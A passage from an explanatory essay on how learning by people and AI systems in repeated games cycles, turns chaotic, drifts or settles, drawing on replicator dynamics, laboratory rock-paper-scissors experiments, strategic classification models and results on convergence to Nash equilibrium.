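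The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. Mathematicians call this recurrence, and it rules out convergence. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours.

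The proof tracks the differences between the accumulated payoffs of a player's actions. These differences change at a rate that depends only on what the opponent is doing, so a cloud of starting states may stretch and twist as it evolves, but its volume stays the same. A conserved quantity, which generalises x(1 − x)y(1 − y), keeps the cloud inside a bounded region. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow with both properties must be recurrent, because a cloud of constant volume in a bounded region must keep overlapping places where it has already been.

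If no equilibrium uses every action, the actions that appear in no equilibrium die out, and play keeps shifting among the rest. If the only equilibrium is a single pair of actions, play converges to it.

Recurrence is a weaker property than cycling. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that replicator paths are true cycles when only two quantities can vary, as in rock-paper-scissors within one population. With more quantities, play may return near its starting point at irregular times and by different routes. They also note that the conservation law holds exactly only in continuous time, and that players who learn in discrete steps of fixed size move outwards.

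A player can do well by a common standard of learning, low regret, without ever settling. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single action throughout. Under the replicator equations, ln(1 − x) grows at a rate equal to style B's payoff minus the average payoff of the sender's current mix. On the curve that starts at x = 0.8, the sender's total regret about not always using B therefore peaks at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, and returns to zero by the end of each cycle. The regret about not always using A never rises above zero. The sender's regret averaged over time therefore approaches zero, although play gets no closer to equilibrium.

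### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists also use a test of stability that does not depend on the exact learning rule. Suppose everyone in a population uses one strategy and a small group switches to another. The original strategy is evolutionarily stable if the switchers, whom biologists call mutants, always earn less than the rest.

Zhou (2016), in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, analyses a single population in which a win is worth w, a tie 1 and a loss 0. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone plays each action a third of the time. If w is 4 and a tenth of the population switches to always playing rock, these mutants average 1.67 against the original players, as everyone does, but only 1 against each other, because they always tie. Their overall average is 1.60, compared with 1.67 for the others, so they should die out. In general, mutants who depart from equal mixing tie with each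 other more than a third of the time. This lowers their average if w is above 2, because a tie is then worth less than the average of a win and a loss, and raises it if w is below 2. Equal mixing is therefore evolutionarily stable only if w is above 2. Under the replicator equations, play spirals in towards equal mixing if w is above 2, spirals away from it if w is below 2, and circles it if w equals 2.

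The argument depends on mutants meeting each other, which cannot happen when the two sides of a game are separate populations, as senders and filters are. If filters check for A half the time, senders who switch to using A every time earn the same as the others, so selection does not remove them. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that in games of this kind only strict equilibria pass the test, those in which any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, because each action in the mix earns the same.

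The form-filling game, where a person and a program both score when their formats match, has two strict equilibria, one for each format, while the filter game has none. The volume argument leads to the same conclusion without assuming a zero-sum game. Whenever an action's payoff depends only on what the other population does, a set of mixed states keeps its volume and cannot shrink to a point. Replicator dynamics between people and machines can therefore settle on matching habits, but cannot hold the two sides at a mixed equilibrium without something else, such as exploration.

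### Adaptive dynamics for continuous traits

The replicator equations need a list of strategies, but a spammer's volume or a filter's strictness can take any value in a range. Adaptive dynamics covers this case. It assumes that nearly everyone has the same trait value, s, and compares their payoff with that of a rare mutant whose value, z, is slightly different. If slightly higher values earn more, mutants with higher values take over and s rises at a speed proportional to the slope of the mutant's payoff at z = s. With one such equation for each side, the spammer and the filter each move uphill in payoff in small steps, as gradient learners do, and the equilibrium is stable if the product of their best-response slopes is below 1.

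Adaptive dynamics can also describe a population that splits. Suppose a message's style lies on a scale and readers respond best to style 0, so a sender who uses style z loses c·z². The filter targets the typical style s, so the sender gains k·(z − s)² by being different. At z = s the slope of the payoff is −2cs, so the population moves to style 0. When the population is at 0, a mutant with style z has a payoff of (k − c)·z². If k is smaller than c, the population stays there. If k is larger, mutants on both sides of 0 do better than everyone else, and the population divides into two groups that move apart, which biologists call evolutionary branching. An operator who watched only the average style would see it settle at 0 and might miss the split.

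The method assumes that mutations are small and rare. This is reasonable for habits that people adjust gradually, but less so for filters, because a company can release one with a very different threshold overnight.

### Do people go round in circles?

Rock-paper-scissors is a useful test of these ideas on people. Players at the Nash equilibrium choose at random, so a group's choices should not cycle. Evolutionary models instead predict that a group that plays rock slightly too often will move towards paper, then scissors, then rock again.

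In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) had groups of eight people play rock–paper–scissors games on computers. Each person's payoff depended at every moment on the whole group's choices, and a coloured heat map showed which choices would currently pay best. When players could change their strategies only slowly and continuously, the group's mix of strategies moved in distinct cycles, whose size, speed and direction fitted standard learning models. Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. The researchers counted the cycles by drawing a line, or "tripwire", across the space of possible mixes and recording crossings in each direction.

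Cason and colleagues also ran control sessions in which everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds, and found weak cycles or none. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports two mathematical mistakes in the tripwire count. After correcting them and placing tripwires throughout the strategy space, it finds significant cycles in the control sessions too.

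A larger experiment supports the view that people also cycle when they play in separate rounds. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds. In every round a computer paired the members at random, and each player saw only their own result and their opponent's choice. A loss earned nothing, a tie earned 1 point, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group. The students received money in proportion to their points.

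The researchers plotted each group's choices in a round as a point in a triangle, with the even split of two rocks, two papers and two scissors at the centre. They measured the angle the point turned around the centre between rounds, counting turns from rock towards paper to scissors as positive and turns the other way as negative. The net number of laps is the sum of these angles divided by a full turn. Players who chose at random would produce as many turns one way as the other.

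| Points for a win | Is equal mixing evolutionarily stable? | Laps per 100 rounds (± standard error) | Laps predicted from responses to the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | no | 3.1 ± 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | borderline | 2.7 ± 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | yes | 3.1 ± 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 9 | yes | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | yes | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues left out one group whose members hardly ever changed their choices. Of the other 59, 48 had a net rotation in the predicted direction, and the average rotation was significantly above zero at every payoff. Rotation was slightly faster in the second half of the sessions, so it did not die out as players gained experience. It was slow, taking about 30 to 55 rounds per lap, and hard to see in any single player's record. On average, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%.

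The table's last column comes from a simple model of what players did after a win, a tie or a loss. Winners tended to repeat their choice. When the payoff for a win was at least 2, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten the opponent they had just met. These tendencies, measured from the same players, are enough to reproduce the speed of the rotation. A model in which players respond only to their own last choice, not to the result, predicts almost no rotation.

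The experiments support evolutionary game theory's prediction about the direction of movement, but give less support to its prediction about stability. Equal mixing should attract a population when the payoff is high and repel it when the payoff is low, but the researchers found no significant relation between the payoff and the speed of rotation. In a group of six, individual choices keep moving the group away from the centre, so rotation can continue even when the equilibrium is stable. All participants played against other people, so the experiments give no direct evidence about groups that face a machine.

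### When one side is a single model

Replicator dynamics fits a market in which many people deal with many competing systems. It fits less well when one company retrains one model that everybody uses. If a single filter checks for one style at a time, y is either 0 or 1, and retraining makes it jump from one to the other. Chance also matters more, because one unrepresentative batch of training data can change the filter that every sender faces, whereas lucky and unlucky results average out in a large population. Finally, replicator dynamics can only spread strategies already in use, but a company can deploy a check that no filter has used before.

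Even when there are many AI agents, they may not behave like a population. Han and colleagues point out that models of mixed societies usually treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together. They suggest models with several levels, in which individuals interact with individuals and organisations with organisations.

Many existing models also hold the AI's behaviour fixed. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. People copy successful members of their own group, while the AI agents never change. When people nearly always copy whoever earns more, about 58 AI agents that refuse unfair offers, alongside 100 human receivers, are enough to establish fair splits. AI agents that always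 make fair offers have no effect on their own. The result shows how a fixed policy can steer a population that imitates, but the model leaves out how the AI would adapt to people.

One way to include a single adaptive model is to apply the replicator equations only to its users, as Eden Saig and Nir Rosenfeld do for users who thrive when the model classifies them correctly. Another is to track a few overall quantities instead of strategies. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links human cognition, data quality and a language model's capability in a loop of use and retraining. In its simulation, greater reliance on AI can move the loop to an equilibrium with less diversity and worse results.

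### Banks that retrain and borrowers who adapt

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, let both sides adapt. Banks, which can be moderate or strict, use algorithms to decide who gets a loan. Good borrowers, who would repay anyway, choose whether to spend 5 on making their application look stronger. Bad borrowers, who would not repay as they are, can spend 5 on real improvement or 1 on faking it. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower. A bank gains 10 from a loan that is repaid and loses 50 on one that goes bad. Half of the borrowers are good. Banks, good borrowers and bad borrowers all adapt according to replicator equations.

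At first, moderate banks cannot detect faking, and strict banks accept only good borrowers who have paid to look stronger. Bad borrowers therefore always do better by faking than by improving, because faking is cheaper and leads to the same decision. From all 8,000 starting points tested, banks become strict, good borrowers pay for improvements they do not need, and bad borrowers fake and get no loan. If moderate banks could detect every fake, 96% of starting points would instead lead to an outcome in which banks are moderate, good borrowers pay nothing extra, and bad borrowers really improve.

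Perfect detection is unrealistic, so Couto and colleagues also consider strict banks that tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who improve. The populations then cycle if moderate banks and improving borrowers are common enough at the start. Good borrowers stop paying the unnecessary cost, and the equations for the banks and bad borrowers take the same form as those of the filter game. Faking spreads while more than 92% of banks are moderate, and moderate banks become more common while fewer than 20% of bad borrowers fake. Over a cycle, an average of 92% of banks are moderate and 20% of bad borrowers fake. From most other starting points, the populations don't cycle, and moderate and strict banks coexist while all bad borrowers improve and all good borrowers pay the unnecessary cost.

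The speed of retraining affects which of the model's fixed points the populations reach, but not where those points are or whether they are stable. In the first version of the model, with 85% good borrowers and a gain of 20 from a repaid loan, two outcomes are stable. In the one that is worse for the banks, they all stay moderate while bad borrowers fake and get loans. This outcome is reached from 30% of starting points when banks adapt as fast as borrowers, and from 52% when banks adapt five times as fast. This is probably because fast banks become moderate before good borrowers have learned to pay for a stronger application, and those borrowers then have no reason to start.

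This does not fully agree with earlier work by Tijana Zrnic and co-authors, in which faster updating by the decision-maker lowered the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Zrnic's model has one decision-maker instead of a population of competing banks.

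## How common are loops that never settle, and can a better learning rule prevent them?

When each side has only two actions, cycles like the one between the sender and the filter are uncommon. Best-response play depends on each side's best response to each of the other's two actions. These four best responses can combine in 16 ways, and only two of them produce a cycle. If all payoffs are independent random numbers, play therefore cycles in one game out of eight.

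Larger games cycle far more often. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated games with random payoffs and looked for best-response cycles. They varied the number of actions and the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 when the payoffs are unrelated and 1 when both players always want the same thing. With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycle. With 30 actions each and unrelated payoffs, 16% had no cycle, 36% had only cycles, and 48% had both a cycle and a pure equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises). In games with both, the starting point determines whether play settles.

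Size matters because larger games have more cycles but, on average, no more pure equilibria. If two players each have n actions and their payoffs are unrelated, there are n² combinations of actions, and each has a 1/n² chance of being a best response for both players. The average number of pure equilibria is therefore one, however large the game. Competition removes even that one equilibrium, because a combination that is very good for one player tends to be bad for the other.

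### Cycles by type of game

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, calculate how many cycles to expect in five types of random game and how long the cycles are. With unrelated payoffs, the average number of cycles in which each player uses exactly ℓ actions is

(1/ℓ) · (1 − 1/n)² · (1 − 2/n)² · … · (1 − (ℓ − 1)/n)²

For ℓ = 1, the formula gives an average of 1 pure equilibrium. When each player has 100 actions, it gives an average of 0.49 cycles for ℓ = 2, 0.31 for ℓ = 3, and about 1.7 for all ℓ ≥ 2 combined. The table compares the five types at this size. The cycle counts for antisymmetric and zero-sum games are approximations that improve as n grows.

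| Type of game, 100 actions each | Pure equilibria (average) | Longer cycles (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated payoffs | 1 | 1.7 |
| Symmetric (swapping roles swaps the payoffs) | 2 | 2.1 |
| Antisymmetric (swapping roles also reverses their sign) | 1 | 1.7 |
| Zero-sum | almost 0 | 1.7 |
| Common interest (identical payoffs) | 50 | 0 |

The cycles are short compared with the size of the game. With unrelated payoffs and 100 actions, the average cycle uses fewer than five of each player's actions, and at most 14% of games contain a cycle that uses ten or more. Karelas and colleagues prove that the length of the longest cycle typically grows in proportion to the square root of the number of actions, so quadrupling the number of actions only doubles it. Players who never settle may therefore stop using nearly all their actions. Common-interest games, by contrast, are potential games, so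 play stops at one of about 50 equilibria, depending on where it starts.

### Do cycles predict the failure of other learning rules?

Real players rarely just best-respond to the last move, so Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer tested six other rules.

| Rule | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Repeats actions more often if they pay better than the player has come to expect |
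| Fictitious play | Best-responds to how often the other has used each action |
| Replicator dynamics | Shifts probability towards actions that pay more than the average |
| Experience-weighted attraction | Keeps a score for each action, which fades over time and rises with the payoff the action earned or would have earned, and favours actions with high scores |
| Experience-weighted attraction with noise | Does the same, but updates after every single move instead of after a long batch |
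| Level-k learning | Predicts the other's next strategy by assuming that the other uses experience-weighted attraction, and responds to the prediction |

They ran each rule on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points per game. For each game they calculated an index, the number of a player's actions that lie on cycles divided by the number that lie on cycles or pure equilibria. When they grouped games with the same cycles and equilibria, this index explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

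The index works less well for single games. A player with some inertia can leave a cycle if two actions have almost the same payoff. In an example from the paper, the best response has a payoff of 16, and another action, with a payoff of 15, leads to an equilibrium. Fictitious play also fails less often than expected from the index, because it can settle at mixed equilibria, which plain best response cannot. When the learning rules fail to settle, they seldom follow the best-response cycle, and their motion is typically chaotic. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure that makes settling hard in general.

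### Do real games resemble random ones?

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer compare their approach with the ecologist Robert May's, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones, and ecologists still study how. Real games may also differ from random ones, but the paper has no data on this.

Real loops probably differ from random games in some ways. In a random game, neighbouring actions have unrelated payoffs, whereas a slightly stricter filter usually performs about as well as before. Designers can also choose the game, and potential games and games with strategic complements have no best-response cycles when players take turns. A company that makes an assistant wants users to succeed at most of their tasks, which pushes the correlation between their payoffs towards 1. A spammer and a filter have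 nearly opposite interests and many possible actions, so the random model is more worrying for them. Recommenders fall in between, because viewer and company both gain from a good suggestion but may disagree about how long the viewer should stay. The correlation of payoffs is a better first guide to whether a particular loop will cycle than the share of all games that do.

### How steps turn a circle into a spiral

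Under the replicator equations, play in the filter game circles at a constant distance, but programs update in steps. In its simplest form, experience-weighted attraction gives each action a score Q and updates it by

Q(t+1) = (1 − α)·Q(t) + payoff

The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here α is the fraction of the old score that the player forgets at each step, and β, the intensity of choice, measures how strongly differences in score affect behaviour.

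Suppose that a win in the filter game earns 1 and a loss −1, and that each side updates after a long batch of messages, so that chance averages out. Let u be the logarithm of the sender's odds of using style A, and v the logarithm of the filter's odds of checking for A. Both are zero at the equilibrium. Close to it,

u(t+1) = (1 − α)·u(t) − β·v(t)

v(t+1) = (1 − α)·v(t) + β·u(t)

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √((1 − α)² + β²). If the players forget nothing (α = 0), this factor is above 1 for every β, so play spirals outwards. This happens because each step moves along a tangent to the circle around the equilibrium and so ends slightly outside it. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With β = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37%. With β = 0.01, the increase is about 3% per lap.

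A little forgetting makes play spiral inwards instead of outwards. When both sides forget, this happens if β² is less than 2α − α². For β = 0.1, each side must forget just over 0.5% of its scores at each step. If only the filter forgets, it must forget slightly more than 1%. The filter's operator could therefore steady this particular loop without help from the senders.

### From spirals to chaos

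An outward spiral in a two-action game cannot continue forever. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* that experience-weighted attraction leads to regular cycles or chaos when best responses cycle and the players adapt quickly enough. Two changing quantities cannot produce chaos in continuous time, but they can when players update in steps. The chaotic play is still nearly cyclical, so an attentive opponent might learn to predict it.

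With a third action, chaos can appear even in continuous time, as Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 for two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player's strategy has two free probabilities, so the loop has four changing quantities. When a tie earns one player a bonus at the other's expense, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos. Because the game is still zero-sum, even chaotic play keeps returning close to where it began.

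*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studied random games with 50 actions per player, where a state consists of 98 free probabilities. Strategies settled at a point, followed a cycle or became chaotic, depending on how the players' payoffs were correlated and on the players' memory. In the most complex cases, an action could be very likely for a short time and then drop to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of rapid change, much as prices do in financial markets.

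Whether either side can exploit chaotic play depends partly on how many dimensions the play moves in. If play follows a cycle or a simple chaotic path, an observer can predict what comes next by looking up similar moments in the record. With many dimensions, similar moments are so rare that no realistic amount of data would be enough to do this. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture, but have not proved, that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning rule would produce complex chaos.

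More players make settling less likely still. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated when experience-weighted attraction has a single stable resting point in random games with very many actions. If the players' payoffs are unrelated and suitably scaled, the ratio α/β must exceed √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. Below it, play is mostly chaotic when interests conflict, but usually settles at one of several stable points when they align. The calculation is approximate, and simulations could test it only for small games, such as five players with four actions each.

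### What a longer memory does

The ratio α/β matters because forgetting limits how far scores can move apart. If one action earns one point more than another at every step, the gap between their scores grows towards 1/α. At that limit, the player favours the better action by odds of e^(β/α) to 1. With β = 0.05, a player who forgets 10% per step favours it by 1.6 to 1, while one who forgets 1% favours it by 148 to 1. A player with a long memory reacts strongly to small but persistent differences, and two such players can keep causing each other to change strategy.

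Forgetful players settle more easily, often because they hardly distinguish between good and bad actions. Their resting point is therefore close to choosing at random and may be far from any Nash equilibrium. An operator who shortens a program's memory to stop a cycle may end up with a program that has learned little.

A long memory can also steady learning if the player averages past payoffs instead of adding them up. This is why the recorded frequencies in fictitious play converge in two-action games even when best responses cycle. The full version of experience-weighted attraction has a parameter that runs from 0 for pure averaging to 1 for pure adding, and Galla and Farmer set it to 1. They report that the values that fit people's choices in laboratory games range from 0.15 to 0.99. The warning about long memories may therefore apply to people in some games but not in others.

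Galla and Farmer estimate from the same experiments that α/β is about 0.03 for people, which could put them in or near the chaotic range in games that are not zero-sum. Placing them in that range is an extrapolation, because the calculation assumes many possible actions and the people had only a few.

Galla and Farmer also found that zero-sum games are the most stable, although best-response cycles are most common in these games. The size of the learning steps probably explains the difference. If the steps are small enough, any forgetting makes two-player zero-sum play spiral inwards, as in the filter game. Sanders and colleagues find the same for random games with many actions. With both papers' payoffs on the same scale, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer used an intensity of choice at least a hundred times higher, which makes players overshoot.

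### Does any rule always reach a Nash equilibrium?

People and AI systems often do not know each other's payoffs. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's choices depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. All six rules above are uncoupled except level-k learning, which needs the other player's payoffs to predict that player's next strategy.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in the 2000s that if players remember only the last round and never change their rule, no uncoupled rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player whose action is already a best response has to keep playing it because, as far as the player can tell, everyone else may be playing a best response too, which would make the current state an equilibrium. In some games with three or more players, this prevents them from reaching the actual equilibrium.

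Such games may be rare. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, study a simple uncoupled rule: in each round, each player best-responds with some probability and otherwise repeats its last action. They prove that when there are many players with few actions each, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium from every start in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. Nearly all of these games contain cycles, but the random timing lets play escape from them. The result does not cover how long this takes, or the case of one person and one program with many actions each.

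Hart and Mas-Colell also found an uncoupled rule with randomness that approaches equilibrium, at least approximately. Milionis and colleagues therefore consider rules without randomness or memory, but let the players know everything about the game. Their impossibility theorem concerns a game with three actions per player whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides. If a continuous rule drew every state onto this loop and held it there, the loop and the space of all strategy combinations would have the same number of holes. The loop has one and the space has none, so no such rule exists.

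The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence based on chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. Milionis and colleagues prove that in their game, the chain-recurrent states are never exactly the Nash equilibria, whatever the rule. A rule can still reach an equilibrium from every starting point. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a rule that picks one equilibrium and heads straight for it does this, even in this game. The popular summary, that every rule has starting points from which play never reaches an equilibrium, therefore overstates the theorem. If this rule also rests at all the other equilibria, it still fails the strict test. Tiny nudges can move play along the loop to the far side and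 then off it, and the rule then brings play back across the middle, so states in the middle are chain recurrent too.

The game is also degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences between payoffs. Almost all games lack such coincidences, and Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that passes the strict test in those games by heading straight for one equilibrium. They prove a more robust result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. This result covers a range of games near the original one, and calculations suggest that it holds for gains of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

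A rule that moves players straight to an equilibrium is of little use if they don't know where one is. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a rule whose steps are each easy to compute can converge in every game, even if it takes very many steps. Their answer centers on two classes of problems from computer science, P and PPAD. P contains the problems that computers can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. If the two classes were equal, computers could find an equilibrium efficiently in every two-player game.

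The paper proves that the straight-line rule cannot have steps that are easy to compute in all games unless P = PPAD. A single step shows the direction of the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy, so if the steps were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too. A more elaborate rule, which sends different regions towards different equilibria, cannot have easily computed steps either unless NP = RP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for a huge range of hard problems. Biggar and colleagues also prove a broader theorem about rules with a measure of progress, a number that changes in one direction until play reaches equilibrium. If both the steps and this measure were easy to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, which most researchers consider unlikely.

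The broadest statement, still a conjecture, is that if any rule whose steps are easy to compute converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD, whether or not the rule has an easy measure of progress. The paper also shows why one common method is unlikely to prove this. Suppose someone claims to have such a rule and will reveal its step at any state we choose. If P ≠ PPAD, they can answer with tiny steps that we could have computed ourselves, and later extend these answers to a rule that converges. A proof would therefore have to use how the rule computes its steps, because we may learn nothing from the steps alone.

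Some modified learning rules do converge in particular classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. But most of these guarantees assume that both players follow the right rule, and an AI company chooses only the rule for its own side.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

A more modest aim is to do well on average. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using its best single action in every round. Under a no-regret rule, average regret per round tends to zero, whatever the other side does. Multiplicative weights achieves this if its step size suits the number of rounds. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.019. The rule is uncoupled, and its guarantee holds against people as well as programs.

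If all players have vanishing regret, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others played as before. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a player has low regret when no fixed action would have done much better on average against the others' past play.

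Suppose a person and a program play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero. Both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, and they repeat this cycle. Every round is a tie, so both average zero. Against the same opponent, always playing rock would have brought one tie, one loss and one win in every three rounds, which also averages zero. The same holds for paper and scissors. Neither player therefore has any regret, and their record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each could have won every round by playing the next action in the cycle.

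The guarantee is also weak when both sides want the same thing. In the form-filling game, suppose the person and the program match 60% of the time, with both the matches and the mismatches split evenly between the two formats. Each earns 0.6 on average, and either would have earned 0.5 by always using one format. This too is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although they could have matched every time. The guarantee is stronger in two-player zero-sum games, because average payoffs approach their equilibrium values and each side's frequencies approach the set of equilibrium strategies. But Milionis and colleagues note that play from day to day can be chaotic even in these games.

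Regret has a further limitation when the other side adapts, because it holds the other side's past moves fixed. A video site's records may show that suggesting only news would have earned more clicks from the same viewers on the same days, but not how those viewers would have behaved after a year of only news. A program can therefore have no regret and still have led its users and itself to a worse outcome than another course of action would have.

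### Describing play that never settles

We can also ask which sets of states play cannot leave once it enters them. To find these sets, we draw a graph with a point for every combination of single actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching to a best response. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that no arrow leaves and in which every point can be reached from every other by following arrows. A strict pure equilibrium is a sink with a single point. The form-filling game has two single-point sinks, one for each format, while the filter game has one sink that contains all four combinations.

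Sinks can greatly narrow a forecast. A random game with unrelated payoffs and 100 actions per player has 10,000 combinations but only 2.7 sinks on average. On average, one of these is a pure equilibrium and the rest are cycles of about nine combinations each. If the players take turns best-responding, play will end up in one of these small sets, though we may not be able to say where it will be at a given moment.

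Chain-recurrent sets do the same for mixed strategies. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that outside these sets some quantity always decreases along the path of play, so play must approach one of them. But the sets can be too broad to be useful. Under the replicator equations, every state of the filter game is chain recurrent, because small nudges can carry play from one closed curve to the next. Adding exploration makes the equilibrium the only chain-recurrent state in which both sides use both options.

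Biggar and colleagues propose defining a game's meaning by where repeated play leads. For any distribution of starting points, the meaning is the probability that play ends in each attractor of the replicator dynamics. An attractor is roughly a set of states that draws in all play from nearby. They conjecture that computers can find these attractors efficiently in every game, which would make them easier to find than Nash equilibria if P and PPAD differ. In the form-filling game, if all starting points are equally likely, people and the program settle on format A in half of cases and format B in the other half. If the program starts by using A with probability 0.9 and people's starting habits are still evenly spread, they settle on A in 90% of cases.

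## When does the loop drift instead of settling or cycling?

Feedback loops can drift for three reasons. Chance can move play among strategies that do equally well, rare mistakes can push a population from one equilibrium to another, and play can slowly change the payoffs or the players.

### Chance among equally good options

Suppose a program reads two date formats equally well, and people pick up a format by copying one another. Neither format has an advantage, but each format's share of users still changes because people happen to copy some colleagues more often than others. Biologists call this neutral drift. If one randomly chosen person at a time copies another chosen at random, the expected change in each share is always zero, but one format eventually dies out. A format that starts with 30% of people has a 30% chance of being the one that survives.

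When N people start evenly split between two formats, one format disappears after an average of about 0.69·N acts of copying per person. That is 69 per person in a group of 100 and 690,000 in a group of a million, so neutral drift is usually too slow to matter in a large population.

A shared AI model can make a large population drift as fast as a small one. For example, an assistant might learn from a sample of n documents how often to suggest each format, and its users might follow the suggestions. If a share p of documents currently use one format, each retraining adds a random error of about √(p(1 − p)/n) to that share. With an even split and a sample of 100 documents, the error is about 5 percentage points per retraining, no matter how many people use the assistant.

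Neutral drift can also remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. In the version of the sender's game with a third style, the filter blocks that style a quarter of the time, and senders always use it at equilibrium. The filter's probability of checking for A can then drift between ¼ and ¾ without changing how many messages get through, so the drift would not show up in the record of blocked messages. If the probability falls below ¼, style A gets through more than three quarters of the time, and senders switch to it.

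### Rare mistakes that change a convention

Suppose 20 colleagues can each write their notes as free text or in a template that an AI assistant can search. Free text is worth 3 to each of them, whatever the others do. The template is worth 4 times the share of the group that uses it, so it is worth 4 if everyone uses it and 2 if half do. Using the template is a best response when at least three quarters of the group, or 15 people, use it. At exactly 15 the two options tie, and we assume people then choose the template. It is an equilibrium for everyone to use free text and also for everyone to use the template, and everyone prefers the second.

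In each round, everyone picks the best response to the previous round's shares, except that each person has a small, independent chance of picking the other option by mistake. If all 20 people use free text, 15 have to make a mistake in the same round to establish the template. If all 20 use the template, six mistakes in a round are enough to end its use, because only 14 users remain.

| Chance of a mistake per person per round | Average wait until the group abandons the template | Average wait until the group abandons free text |
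|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 rounds | 10¹¹ rounds |
| 5% | 3,000 rounds | 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds |
| 1% | 29 million rounds | 7 × 10²⁵ rounds |

In the long run, the group therefore almost always uses free text. Even with a 10% mistake rate, the template is the convention in less than one round in a billion. As mistakes become rarer, both waits get longer, but the wait to leave free text grows much faster, so the template's share of rounds approaches zero.

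An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) showed that continuing mistakes drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players best-respond to incomplete information about others' past choices. When mistakes are very rare, one convention typically prevails almost all the time, and Young gives a general method for calculating which one.

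In games like the one with the notes, the risk-dominant convention survives, meaning the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to do either. Such a person expects 3 from free text and 2 from the template. Safety under uncertainty therefore matters more than how well people do once they all agree.

This prediction may take too long to come true to matter. With one round a day and 1% mistakes, a group that starts with the template will keep it for about 80,000 years on average, so in practice the convention depends on the group's history.

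The prediction also assumes that mistakes are equally common under both conventions, but people who are unhappy with a convention may experiment more. If each person tries the template 30% of the time while free text prevails, but slips up only 1% of the time once the template is established, the template prevails in more than 99.9% of rounds. The better convention can also win if people copy whoever does best instead of best-responding. If they respond noisily, a single mistake can start a series of small steps away from an equilibrium, which makes the waits much shorter.

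AI systems undermine the assumption that mistakes are independent. If one assistant writes the notes for six of the 20 colleagues, a single faulty update can end the group's use of the template. A default setting that covers 15 of them can establish the template in one round. A few decisions by the assistant's maker may therefore determine which convention prevails, regardless of which one is stochastically stable.

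### When play changes the payoffs

Neutral drift and mistakes do not change the game itself. In 2016, Joshua Weitz and co-authors published a model in which people's strategies change a resource, and the state of the resource changes which strategy does best.

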